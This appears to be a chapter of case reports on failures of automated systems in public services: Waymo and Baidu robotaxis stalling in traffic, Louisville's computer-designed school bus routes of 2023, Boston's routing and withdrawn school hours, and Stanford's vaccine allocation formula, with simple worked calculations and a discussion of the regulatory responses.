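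No one knows how much the robotaxis added to that evening's congestion. The blackout alone would have caused serious jams, and police had to direct traffic at junctions. To estimate Waymo's share, researchers would need to compare, for example, bus travel times in darkened districts with many robotaxis and in similar districts with few. The ambulance's delay is easier to attribute, because witnesses can see which car is in the way. Even so, a human driver might have blocked the same ambulance during a blackout, though probably not for 40 minutes.

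### Why the requests piled up

A simple calculation shows how a fleet can cope on ordinary days and fail in a blackout. The average number of staff busy at once is

$$\text{staff busy} = \frac{\text{cars} \times \text{minutes per request}}{\text{minutes between the start of one request and the next}}$$

In this example, each request takes one minute. The numbers are invented, apart from a fleet size close to the real one.

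| Cars | Each car asks | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | once an hour | about 13 |
| 50 | every five minutes | 10 |
| 800 | every five minutes | 160 |

A company with 20 remote staff could manage 800 cars on a normal day, or 50 cars in a blackout. With 800 cars in a blackout, the staff can answer only 20 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 40 minutes. It drives for four minutes and stands still for 36, so about 720 of the 800 cars are stationary at any moment.

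Doubling the staff to 40 would help little, because 640 cars would still be stationary. Reducing requests would work much better. The original 20 staff could cope again if each car sent a request only once an hour.

A company with 50 cars would probably employ fewer than 20 remote staff, and a team of three would also fall behind in a blackout. But the company would need only seven more people, whom it might find around the office, and at worst a few dozen cars would block the streets. A company with 800 cars and 20 remote staff would have to find another 140 people within minutes.

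The real backlog was much milder than in this example, since the cars averaged only two long stops each in 11 hours. Outsiders cannot put the real numbers into the formula, because Waymo also declined to tell the city how many cars it has for each remote worker. However, Waymo's explanation fits the calculation. The company said that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them "to match our current scale".

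This was therefore a harm of scale, but Waymo could have found it before a real blackout. It had the few numbers needed for the calculation, and could have simulated a power cut across its whole service area to see how the queue would grow. Officials had also warned about stationary cars. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that SFCTA asked the state in January 2023 to refuse Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. SFCTA cited emergency calls about driverless cars that had blocked traffic for periods ranging from minutes to hours.

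### Changes in 2026

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there the reason for the dark signals. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo director as saying that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The company also added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and gave its emergency hotline staff more training.

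The remedy could make crossings riskier if the confirmation checks sometimes kept a car from driving into danger. Waymo has not published how often staff told a car to wait, so outsiders cannot judge whether this risk matters. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, sees the outage as a reason to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

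California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The state had been preparing them since 2024, so they were not only a response to the blackout, but several apply to it directly. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. Remote staff must meet new training and qualification standards. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, or where and in what weather it operates. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

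Companies must now report "immobilizations" too, and say whether several of their cars stopped at the same time. The definition covers only a car that stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or a human drives it. By this definition, Waymo would have had to report at most about 63 of its 1,593 stops. The other stops ended when the car drove on by itself, so a backlog of unanswered requests could hold up traffic across a city and hardly appear in the reports. The Public Utilities Commission's two-minute measure would reveal such a backlog, but Waymo still claims confidentiality for the figures in its regular reports.

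### A hundred cars in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, three months after the San Francisco blackout, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic across Wuhan. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu gives a reported total of at least 100 vehicles and notes that police said nobody was hurt. The news site 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) puts the number at 80 to 100 and mentions several rear-end collisions. It reports that the cars had lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a safety rule that stopped them where they were. Some passengers waited almost two hours on an elevated road, and the car's emergency button did not get them help.

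In San Francisco the remote staff were too busy, while in Wuhan the cars apparently could not reach the company's computers at all. Stopping when in doubt is a sensible precaution for a single robotaxi, though it inconveniences the drivers behind it. In both cities, it became dangerous when dozens of cars did it together. A hundred robotaxis stopped on ring roads and elevated highways can cause crashes and trap people.

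Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan the next day. It resumed in three districts in August, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). In June, Chinese officials finished drafting a compulsory national standard that would require a car to handle such situations with its own systems when the connection is poor or remote help fails.

In mid-November 2026, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, the company stopped its Bay Area service before a storm arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). During the blackout, by contrast, it had kept carrying passengers for almost six hours after the first signals failed.

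Waymo's problems on freeways have been harder to fix. In May, it paused freeway rides after cars entered construction zones, then made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July. In November, three cars drove into a closed construction area south of San Francisco, and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. According to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. Waymo then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 9 November, none of which led to a collision or an injury. A fault in software that every car uses affects the whole fleet, though a single update can also correct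 it in every car.

### The crash record

Waymo's safety record on ordinary streets is very good. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes data comparing the crashes on those miles with those human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
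| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The robotaxis had about three serious crashes, compared with roughly 58 for human drivers. They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. By these figures, robotaxis avoided about 840 injury crashes, a benefit to weigh against the blackout when deciding whether to keep them off the streets.

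This is still observation, but it includes a comparison group, which makes it much stronger evidence than a collection of incidents. The group is not random. Waymo builds the human benchmark from police records, adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and corrects the injury figures for crashes not reported to the police. None of these adjustments is exact, but their errors would have to be very large to explain a difference of 82%. Waymo does the analysis itself, using crash reports that federal law requires and that other researchers can check.

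The record excludes freeways, so it provides no evidence on the DMV's concern about construction zones there. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so miles driven in earlier years may be weak evidence about today's cars.

The crash figures also leave out most of what went wrong in the blackout. A crash counts only if something touches the Waymo car, so an ambulance that waits 40 minutes behind one does not affect the figures, even if the delay harms the patient. A city could measure this harm separately by recording every emergency trip that a stationary vehicle delays, counting human-driven and computer-driven vehicles separately, and dividing each count by the miles that kind of vehicle covers.

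## Case report: the Louisville school bus routes of 2023

On 9 August 2023, the public school district of Jefferson County, which covers Louisville, Kentucky, began the school year with bus routes that the company AlphaRoute had designed by computer. *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids* (Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner, 2023) reports that some children never got a bus that morning and others did not get home until nearly 10 p.m. The district then cancelled classes. Younger pupils returned on 18 August and high school pupils on 21 August, according to WHAS11's *AlphaRoute, the consulting company JCPS used, says it did not use AI*.

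A case report can trace a failure step by step, but cannot show how often such failures happen, because people seldom investigate successful launches. The main source is Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit that the district commissioned and received in March 2024. The auditors held 101 interviews, visited 32 schools and received 109 responses to a survey of principals. Few staff had kept meeting notes, so the auditors often had to rely on people's memories. AlphaRoute disputes several findings.

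### Three changes on one day

The first change was a new school choice plan, which the school board approved in June 2022. Before then, many families in West Louisville had no school near home open to them. In 2020, the board heard that 94% of pupils of colour had to leave their community for school, compared with 6% of white pupils. The plan let these families choose a school close to home or one further away. Pupils already enrolled could stay at their current schools, so for several years the buses would have to serve both the old and new boundaries.

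Staff estimated that this would take 100 extra bus routes, and AlphaRoute estimated 125 from its modelling. (A route is everything one bus does in a day, and a run is a single trip between a set of stops and a school.) Prismatic Services found no sign that either estimate reached the board. The district had ended the previous school year with 731 routes, and staff expected to have only about 550 drivers for the next one.

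The district made the other two changes to close that gap. Most schools had started at one of two times. The district spread them over three main start times, 7:40, 8:40 and 9:40, so that a bus could make three runs each morning instead of two. AlphaRoute then designed routes for the new schedule. Its July plan used 567 buses, about a third fewer than the district would have needed for the old routes plus the extra ones for school choice.

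The old routes would therefore have failed too, because the district could not have run them with 550 drivers, whatever software it used. Judging AlphaRoute's plan fairly would require comparing it with other plans for the same number of drivers, which nobody has done.

In March 2022, district staff told the board that a "small number of schools" would move to a 9:55 start that August, with the rest to follow. Within weeks they dropped this first phase and planned instead to launch all three changes everywhere in August 2023. The smaller launch would have tested some of the new timetables on real roads a year earlier, though not the later plan as a whole. Staff could have timed the stops and seen whether a bus that finished one run late could make up the time before the next.

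### What the software had to work with

AlphaRoute sent the district a spreadsheet of questions about its aims and limits. The district answered that its main objective was to "increase overall efficiency in order to improve student experience", and gave later starts for teenagers, less crowded buses and shorter rides as examples. AlphaRoute's note beside this answer begins "reduce bus count". Prismatic Services criticises the company for ignoring crowding and ride times. This is partly unfair, because elsewhere in its notes AlphaRoute lowered the number of older pupils per bus. But it also allowed rides of up to 70 minutes, or 90 for pupils at magnet schools (specialised schools that draw pupils from the whole district). The district's target had previously been 60 minutes.

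Later starts for teenagers had been a main selling point, but 22 of the 62 middle and high schools kept their 7:40 start. In all, 28 still started before 8:30, the earliest time the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends.

The spreadsheet did not cover how many pupils actually rode the bus. AlphaRoute requested that information in June 2023, after the board had fixed the start times, and the district appears to have sent a list of everyone entitled to ride. One district leader told the auditors that staff relied on "gut feeling" about ridership. About 62,700 pupils were eligible, but drivers counted only 51,109 riders in December 2023. Some families may have given up on the buses by then, though state figures show about 50,000 riders in the year before the new routes too.

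Reserving a place for every eligible pupil wastes seats, and it wastes time when a bus goes to a stop where nobody is waiting. Districts with good records often assign more pupils to a bus than it can hold, much as airlines overbook flights. The auditors mention one that assigns up to 150 high school pupils to a single run because it knows only a fraction will ride. They also point to Anne Arundel County in Maryland, which has slightly more eligible pupils than Jefferson County but needs only 519 buses. Prismatic Services had worked on those routes itself, so the example is not neutral.

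AlphaRoute also did not ask in the spreadsheet how long a pupil in a wheelchair needs to board, or how far apart stops should be. The auditors acknowledge that the two sides may have discussed some of this elsewhere.

### Ten minutes a run

Three of the district's answers about timing ended in a question mark, which suggests that the person filling in the spreadsheet did not know the true figures. In its notes, AlphaRoute replaced each answer with a shorter time.

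| Question | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds for each stop | "60?" | 30 |
| Extra seconds for each pupil getting on or off | "10?" | 5 |
| Minutes before the bell that a bus must arrive | "15-20?" | 5 |
| Minutes at a school before the next run | "probably 5-10" | 5 |
| Minutes before dismissal that a bus must arrive | 15–20 "is ideal" | 0 |

Prismatic Services took these values from AlphaRoute's notes and does not separately list those used in the final routes. However, LPM News, Louisville's public radio station, reports in *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout the result of sprawling central office* that AlphaRoute used 30 seconds per stop.

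For an assumed run with 12 stops and 50 pupils, the district's figures give

$$12 \times 60 + 50 \times 10 = 1{,}220\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 20 minutes of standing time. AlphaRoute's give

$$12 \times 30 + 50 \times 5 = 610\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 10. The shorter times remove 10 minutes from each run and 30 minutes from a morning of three runs. The assumed run is close to a typical one. AlphaRoute's plan had about 16,700 morning stops, and the buses later made 1,493 morning runs, which works out at 11 stops and 42 eligible pupils per run.

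The district's figures were guesses, and none of this proves them right. Thirty seconds may be enough at a stop where two teenagers are ready and waiting. But the calculation shows how much depended on the time allowed for each stop, and someone could have settled that question in a week by timing stops on a few dozen buses.

### How a delay grows

Suppose the plan used AlphaRoute's run times but the district's were accurate. Each run then takes 10 minutes longer than planned. Assume also that the timetable has no spare minutes, so a bus is due at each school 5 minutes before the bell, waits there for 5 minutes and then has 55 minutes for the next run.

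| School | Bell | Planned arrival | Actual arrival | Minutes after the bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7:40 | 7:35 | 7:45 | 5 |
| Second | 8:40 | 8:35 | 8:55 | 15 |
| Third | 9:40 | 9:35 | 10:05 | 25 |

If the plan had aimed to arrive 15 minutes before each bell, every bus would have come 10 minutes earlier. Buses would then have reached the first school on time but still been late to the other two. A fixed margin before the bell cannot make up for a delay that grows with every run, so the timetable also needs spare minutes between runs.

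Random delays, caused for example by a road accident or a child who will not board, spread in the same way. If each run has a 1 in 10 chance of a serious delay and the bus cannot make up the time, a serious delay affects the last school on 19% of mornings when the bus makes two runs, 27% when it makes three and 34% when it makes four. Before 2023, drivers usually made two runs each morning and two each afternoon. Under the new plan, 382 of 554 buses made three or more in the morning, and 324 of 564 made four or five in the afternoon.

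The plan also included six minor start times around the main ones, for 33 schools. These extra times could have let a bus fit in a fourth run, but the auditors found only 17 buses that served four or five start times in a morning. For many of the other buses, the minor start times left less time for the next run. The plan had so little slack that small errors were enough to break it. "We had some room for error in our former schedule," Superintendent Marty Pollio said after the first day. "We do not have room for error now."

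### Warnings before the first day

The district largely left its transport staff out of the planning, though they were best placed to spot unrealistic times. The transport director asked to join the planning group and was refused. Staff told Prismatic Services that he was fairly new and had other problems to deal with, and some thought transport specialists would not be objective. A manager from the district's mapping office, who had once worked in transport, represented the department instead.

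In January 2023, AlphaRoute sent the district an outline that required about 570 buses, with "longer walking distances" and "longer time on bus for students". The district received proposed start times and charts of how many buses would be on the road, but did not learn how many pupils would walk further, how far, or how long each driver's day would be. The board approved the start times in March based on this outline, before AlphaRoute delivered a first version of the routes in May.

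According to the auditors, the final routes arrived on about 17 July, 23 days before the start of term. Six of seven comparable districts told the auditors that they also finish their routes by July, but those districts normally adjust existing routes, while nearly every route in Louisville was new. An AlphaRoute representative told the auditors that the July routes were only meant to be "about 80% complete". The district's route coordinators worked 35 days in a row to correct them, mostly by hand because they had had only one training session on the software.

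Drivers got route sheets of more than 30 pages instead of the usual 12 or so. The sheets did not include directions from the bus compound to the first stop, a problem for the many drivers going to areas they did not know.

School principals also saw the problem. In the survey, 77% said they had major concerns when they first saw their routes, and another 20% had a few concerns. Of the 101 principals with concerns, all but seven told someone. One school's team pointed out that some buses were not due until more than an hour after dismissal. According to the auditors, the central office essentially replied "let's see what happens on the first day of school".

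Several days before term started, senior staff also had an internal report that listed more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. That was nearly half of the roughly 150 schools and programmes with bus service. The district still put no extra staff on its transport phone line for the first day.

People had found the lateness on paper, so it was not a harm that only use in the field could reveal. The district went ahead, though it could have opened a few grades at a time, as it did when schools reopened later that month, or postponed the start of term.

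### The first day in numbers

Prismatic Services used the buses' GPS records to compare arrival times with school start times. The table covers the three main start times, and its last row also includes the minor ones.

| Start time | Arrivals with GPS data | After the bell | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:40 | 545 | 243 | 45% |
| 8:40 | 643 | 477 | 74% |
| 9:40 | 440 | 367 | 83% |
| All start times | 1,854 | 1,259 | 68% |

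(The auditors report 82% for the 9:40 schools, but their counts give 83%.) In the afternoon, more than half of the buses arrived after dismissal, and 16% arrived more than 45 minutes after it.

The rise from 45% to 83% would be expected if delays carried over from run to run, but it does not show that the stop times caused them, since any source of delay would produce the same pattern. The GPS data are also missing another 225 morning arrivals, and some buses may count as late because the district had not set the system's boundaries around schools correctly. The auditors do not give these figures for the first day of an earlier year, when some buses were surely late too.

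The problem continued after the first day. In a survey that ended in early January 2024, 76% of principals said transport was worse than the year before, and most of those said it was much worse. The last morning bus usually came more than half an hour after the bell at 39% of the schools with the latest start times, and at 6% of those with the earliest.

Some of the afternoon lateness was part of the plan. The district had told AlphaRoute that a bus could arrive up to 40 minutes after dismissal in one version of the plan and up to an hour in another. Some staff believed they had made clear that the 40-minute allowance was for exceptional cases, but the plan used it widely. The plan also sent some buses to two or more schools that finished at the same time. This happened in 335 of the 1,429 combinations of bus and dismissal time. The children at the second school have to wait, and a teacher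 has to stay with them. Their waiting doesn't increase the number of buses, so minimising that number does nothing to prevent it.

The buses also drove 45% farther, covering 999,211 miles in December 2023 compared with 687,411 in December 2022, which had the same number of school days. Two features of the plan probably account for much of the increase. Up to 90% of runs no longer used the same stops in the morning and the afternoon, a change that AlphaRoute expected to reduce the number of buses by 10%. The share of runs that used a depot, where pupils change from a neighbourhood bus to one for their school, also fell from at least half to less than a fifth. The school choice plan may have added some miles too, so the increase may not be due to AlphaRoute's work alone. A district that counted only its buses would have seen an improvement even though it burned much more fuel.

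### Missing pupils and unsafe stops

The auditors also found faults unrelated to timing. They reported that the July routes mostly left out two schools, Byck Elementary and W.E.B. DuBois Academy, and had no stops for about 1,500 pupils who had stayed at their old schools under the choice plan. Stops were also missing for disabled pupils at five schools. In some cases, the routes did not account for equipment that a disabled pupil's education plan required, although the law entitles the pupil to it.

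Some stops were dangerous. Two pupils would have had to cross Bardstown Road, a large road with no crosswalk there. Other stops were at traffic lights. The software had also treated some day-care centres as homes and expected the children to walk there from the nearest stop. One principal reported that on the first day, 40 pupils got off half a mile from their day-care centre. Revised directions sent some buses across the state line into Indiana and back.

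These mistakes are of different kinds. A detour through Indiana is poor computation, and a test that compared the route with a shorter one would catch it. A missing school is an error in the data or its handling, and checking the plan against the list of schools would reveal it. The walk across Bardstown Road may have satisfied every rule in the software, because nobody had given it a rule about crossings. Aaron Schecter, a professor at the University of Georgia who had not examined AlphaRoute's software, told Loller and colleagues that long walks to a stop might be "algorithmically correct" even though no parent would want them at 6 a.m.

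### The dispute over 5,000 stops

AlphaRoute's main defence is that the district changed the plan. According to the company's statement to WHAS11, district staff added about 5,000 stops between July and the first day of school without properly adjusting the times. Pollio confirmed that staff had not added the time that drivers needed. Prismatic Services says the district had to add the stops because the plan was incomplete, and it estimates the reasons for the additions.

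| Reason for the added stops | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Pupils who had stayed at their old schools and had no stop | 3,000 |
| Pupils with only a morning or only an afternoon stop | 1,250 |
| Day-care centres and after-school programmes | 298 |
| The two schools that the plan mostly left out | 200 |
| Stops on the wrong side of the road | 200 |
| Overloaded buses | 70 |
| Total | 5,018 |

The actual increase was 5,026, so the estimates account for almost every added stop. But the auditors had no records to check their figures against, because neither the district nor AlphaRoute could say how many stops staff had added for each reason. The auditors also assumed that each of the 1,500 pupils at their old schools needed a separate stop in the morning and another in the afternoon. In the plan as a whole, nearly four eligible pupils shared each stop. These 1,500 may have lived further apart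 than most, but some of them could probably have shared stops too.

John Hanlon, AlphaRoute's chief executive, told LPM News that the finding about the two schools was "100% untrue" and that fewer than 100 pupils lacked a morning or afternoon stop. Differing interpretations cannot explain the gap between fewer than 100 and well over 1,500. Anyone with the July route file and the enrolment list that AlphaRoute received could count the pupils without a stop, but neither side has published a count.

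Even if AlphaRoute is right about the pupils, the added stops may not explain most of the delay. About 2,500 morning stops over some 1,500 runs is fewer than two per run. If each stop took two minutes, including the detour, the average run would have been a little over three minutes longer. By comparison, the shorter times in AlphaRoute's notes removed about 10 minutes, if the district's guesses were right. But staff did not spread the stops evenly, and a run that gained six could have fallen far behind and delayed two more schools.

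### Who was late, and who was checking whom

Hanlon also rejects the auditors' timeline. He says the routes AlphaRoute delivered in May were meant to be final, but the district then asked for a new plan using new pupil data, which the district did not send until mid-June. Emails obtained by LPM News support part of this account. A district manager sent data for a "Final Scenario" on 13 June, and the plan was ready on 7 July. LPM News' *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* reports the reply from Tatia Prieto, the founder of Prismatic Services, that the May files were incomplete and that AlphaRoute had shared them only so staff could look at the stop locations.

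The contract contained no delivery dates, although it should have set out what each party owed and when. It was also hard for the board to follow, since the board's papers listed the November 2022 agreement as a "data privacy agreement". The district rarely named anyone to manage such contracts. In total, the district paid AlphaRoute $858,167.

AlphaRoute also accuses Prismatic Services, the auditor, of a conflict of interest because the firm advises districts on routes and start times. Prieto says that her company sells neither algorithms nor routing software and that it disclosed its work in Anne Arundel County when it bid for the audit. The concern is still reasonable, particularly because some board members wanted to hire Prismatic Services to help with the next year's routes. Rob Fulk, the district's new head of operations, also disputed Prieto's judgement, calling her statement that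 the district was short of only 17 drivers "patently false".

The conflict of interest matters most for findings that depend on the auditors' estimates, such as the table of added stops. It matters less for the GPS records, the timing values in the spreadsheet and the principals' warnings, which come from other people's documents and answers. Those findings also reflect as badly on the district as on AlphaRoute.

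### No AI, and earlier trouble in Ohio

After the first day, many people blamed artificial intelligence. AlphaRoute, which grew out of a project with Boston's schools, told WHAS11 that AI "has not once been a part of our work" with the district. This is plausible, since classical optimization can produce such routes without machine learning. AlphaRoute co-founder Dimitris Bertsimas is a leading researcher in that field and co-wrote *The Price of Robustness*.

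The distinction made no difference to the families, though it can matter for rules that cover only AI, such as OMB's for federal agencies.

The district could also have learned from two other cities. Columbus, Ohio, began using AlphaRoute's routes in autumn 2022 under a three-year contract worth $1.6 million. Loller and colleagues report that staff there could not adjust the routes quickly enough with the company's software, and the city went back to its old supplier midyear. Cincinnati hired the company in April 2022 for $150,000, was not satisfied, and had to redo the routes and inspect every stop in person.

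Prismatic Services criticises Jefferson County for never checking the company's references. Neither Ohio city had started when the district signed its first contract in June 2021, but both had experience by March 2023, when the board approved the new start times. A phone call to Columbus would have revealed the same difficulty that Louisville's coordinators had in July. Three cities are not enough to judge the company's record, though, because reporters looked specifically for other troubled clients after Louisville's failure.

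### Louisville's buses since 2023

AlphaRoute sent a team to Louisville on 12 August 2023 to help fix the routes. Three days later, the district ordered software from another supplier, Education Logistics, for $242,000 including installation. The district kept the new start times.

The district's longer-term remedy was to carry fewer pupils, and in 2024 it decided to cut bus service to magnet schools. James Craig, a board member, said it would be negligent to plan more routes than the district had drivers for. LPM News reports that Prismatic Services had advised against the cut as inequitable, and that the Louisville branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, was among those worried that children from low-income families could lose access to magnet schools. Families with a car and a flexible job could still choose one. The plan had begun by giving West Louisville more choice, but families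 who depended on the bus ended up with less. Some pupils had already lost their choice of school in 2023, when the district told them to pick another because no bus could take them to the one they had chosen.

Smaller problems continued. On 6 August 2026, the first day of the school year, a new bus-tracking app confused some parents, Essex reports in *JCPS parents face first-day frustrations with new bus tracking app*. Later that month, the district moved a sixth-grader's stop from the family's driveway to an unsafe road and blamed a mapping error. It moved the stop back less than a day after a local television station reported the family's concerns, Schanie writes in *JCPS blames mapping error for moving 6th grader's bus stop*. This failure was far smaller than that of 2023 and much easier to fix, but families should not need television coverage to have such errors fixed.

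## Case reports: school hours, vaccines, water pipes and tree planting

AlphaRoute grew out of a project in Boston whose software produced bus routes and new school hours. The district kept the routes for years but withdrew the hours before they took effect.

### Boston's bus routes

In 2017, Boston's public schools had the highest transport costs per pupil in the United States, around $2,000 a year, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*. Parents could choose from about ten schools, so the routes were long and complicated, and ten staff members spent thousands of hours drawing them by hand. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led by Dimitris Bertsimas won the district's competition to find a better method.

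The team's program assigns pupils to stops and joins the stops into runs of no more than an hour. It draws up several sets of runs for each school, then picks the sets that let buses serve as many schools as possible. In an invented example, school A needs either five buses on long runs or six on shorter ones, and school B needs six. The long runs end too late for their buses to go on to school B, so the two schools would need 11 buses. The shorter runs end in time for the same six buses to serve both schools. A program that planned each school separately would choose the long runs, which use fewer buses for school A but more overall.

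Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues (2020), in *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, report that the new routes reduced the fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017. This removed about 50 buses and saved up to $5 million a year. Will Eger, a manager at the district, told Route Fifty that neither rides nor walks to the stop got longer. Staff kept adjusting the routes by hand during the year, and the program was in its third year of use when that article appeared.

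These savings came from real buses, which makes them better evidence than a replay of past data. But the figures come from the district and the MIT team. Two of the paper's five authors worked for the district, and one of them, John Hanlon, later ran AlphaRoute. Boston's buses had been late more often than those of other large districts, and none of these accounts covers whether their punctuality changed.

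### The school hours that Boston withdrew

Staggered hours let each bus serve more schools, so the MIT team built a second model to set start times for all schools at once. It balanced bus costs against teenagers' sleep, young children's journeys home after dark, parents' preferences and fairness between groups.

| | Existing hours | Proposed hours |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary students starting after 8 a.m. | 27% | 94% |
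| Elementary pupils dismissed after 4 p.m. | 33% | 15% |
| White students starting between 8 and 9 a.m. | 39% | about 54% |

The figures for secondary students come from *Less Costly, More Equitable Bus Routes Possible, But Lack Political Will* (Sparks, 2019). Under the proposal, about 54% of students in every major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., the slot most parents wanted. The team expected to save another $12 million a year. However, 85% of schools would have had new hours, with a median change of one hour.

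Families learned their schools' new hours in December 2017, nine months before they were due to take effect. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, describes the reaction in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. Some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and parents carried signs such as "Families over algorithms". The district dropped the plan within weeks, although it had consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff.

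One explanation is that better-organized families blocked a fairer plan. Joi Ito, who then directed MIT's Media Lab, came to this view after first siding with the protesters. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recalls that the researchers showed him a photograph of the protesting parents. Nearly all were white, in a district where white families make up about 15%. Withdrawing the plan also left in place the unequal burden of the old hours, under which 30% of black students started before 8 a.m., compared with 10% of white students.

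The other explanation is that the plan put a burden on families that the model did not properly count. The NAACP and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed it, because poorer households have less freedom to rearrange their working hours. Some families with children at different schools would have had to follow up to three bus schedules. A model that scores each school's hours separately cannot account for this. It can also leave out the disruption caused by changing schedules. If two schools of the same size and make-up swap start times, the district's totals stay the same, but every family at both schools has to reorganize its day.

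Both explanations are probably partly right. The photograph shows who came to a meeting, which is weak evidence of what other families wanted. The NAACP's opposition does not show what most black parents thought either. None of these accounts cites a survey of families who had seen their own children's new hours. The district would have learned much more from surveying a random sample of a few hundred of these families than from the crowd or the earlier consultation.

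The team had known from surveys that some families at every school would dislike any change. According to Ito, the team could have added constraints against extreme cases, such as a school day ending at 1:30 p.m. Goodman suggests that it could also have rerun the model with more weight on stability, although this would have made the plan less equal. The district could have published several such versions as drafts. Instead it published a single schedule, and the protest stopped the plan before it took effect.

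The researchers have since claimed less about what such a model can decide. In *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations*, Bertsimas and Delarue say that they do not model family preferences and that a district with school choice is unlikely to adopt a purely mathematical plan in full. Boston used a simplified version of their newer software to compare options for its 2021 summer programme.

### Stanford's first 5,000 vaccines

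In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used a formula to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. Only seven of its roughly 1,300 residents (doctors in training) were chosen, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020), although many residents were treating Covid patients. One resident complained that those chosen included some senior doctors who had been video-calling the residents from home.

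The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) reports that the formula gave each person a score from 0 to 3.48. People earned points for being 65 or older or 25 or younger, for having a job or department with many Covid cases, and under state health guidelines. Most residents are between 25 and 65, so they got no points for age. They also rotate between departments, so they had no fixed location to enter. Residents said a missing location counted as zero points, according to Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020).

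In an example with invented point values, a 66-year-old physician who works from home gets 1 point for age and 1.5 for belonging to a department with many Covid cases, for a total of 2.5. A 29-year-old resident splits the month between that department and intensive care, which is worth 2 points, but scores 0 because the resident's location is blank. Averaging the two departments' points would raise the resident's score to 1.75. This is still below the physician's score because the formula counts which department people belong to, not whether they work in the building.

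The best defence of the formula is that age matters enormously if the goal is to prevent deaths. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, suggest that this was the goal. A person's risk is

$$P(\text{death}) = P(\text{infection}) \times P(\text{death} \mid \text{infection})$$

For illustration, assume that the virus kills 1 in 100 infected people at age 66 and 1 in 5,000 at age 29. If the physician at home has a 1% chance of infection over the next few weeks and the resident has a 20% chance, the physician's risk of death is 1 in 10,000 and the resident's is 1 in 25,000. A hospital that wanted only to prevent deaths among its staff could therefore be right to vaccinate the physician first.

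But a hospital in a pandemic also needs its residents at work and wants to keep them from infecting patients. Niraj Sehgal, Stanford's chief medical officer, told The Stanford Daily that different weights favour different groups. He is right, but no reasonable choice of weights justifies treating a blank field as if it meant no risk.

Stanford could have found the problem by running the formula on its staff list and counting the residents among the top 5,000. Speaking to Ross and Brodwin, Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, proposed a similar test in which staff would enter their own age, job and level of training. The shortage of residents would have been hard to overlook, since a lottery for 5,000 doses among 25,000 people would have given places to about 260 of them. However, Mary Leonard, who chairs the paediatrics department, wrote that most residents were within the first 10,000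 places, so a test with 10,000 doses might have looked acceptable.

The chief residents wrote that Stanford's leaders had identified the error on Tuesday and decided not to correct it before releasing the list later that week. Sehgal declined to comment on this, but said that the lists were meant only for review and that people had mistaken them for final.

The delay was short for most residents. More than 200 residents and fellows protested on Friday 18 December, and by Monday night Stanford had vaccinated more than 600. Departments now named the people at highest risk. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had done something similar from the start, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*. A panel of doctors, administrators and ethicists put everyone who worked in Covid units and emergency rooms, including cleaners,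 in the same priority group. Nurses and residents received just over half of the first 896 doses.

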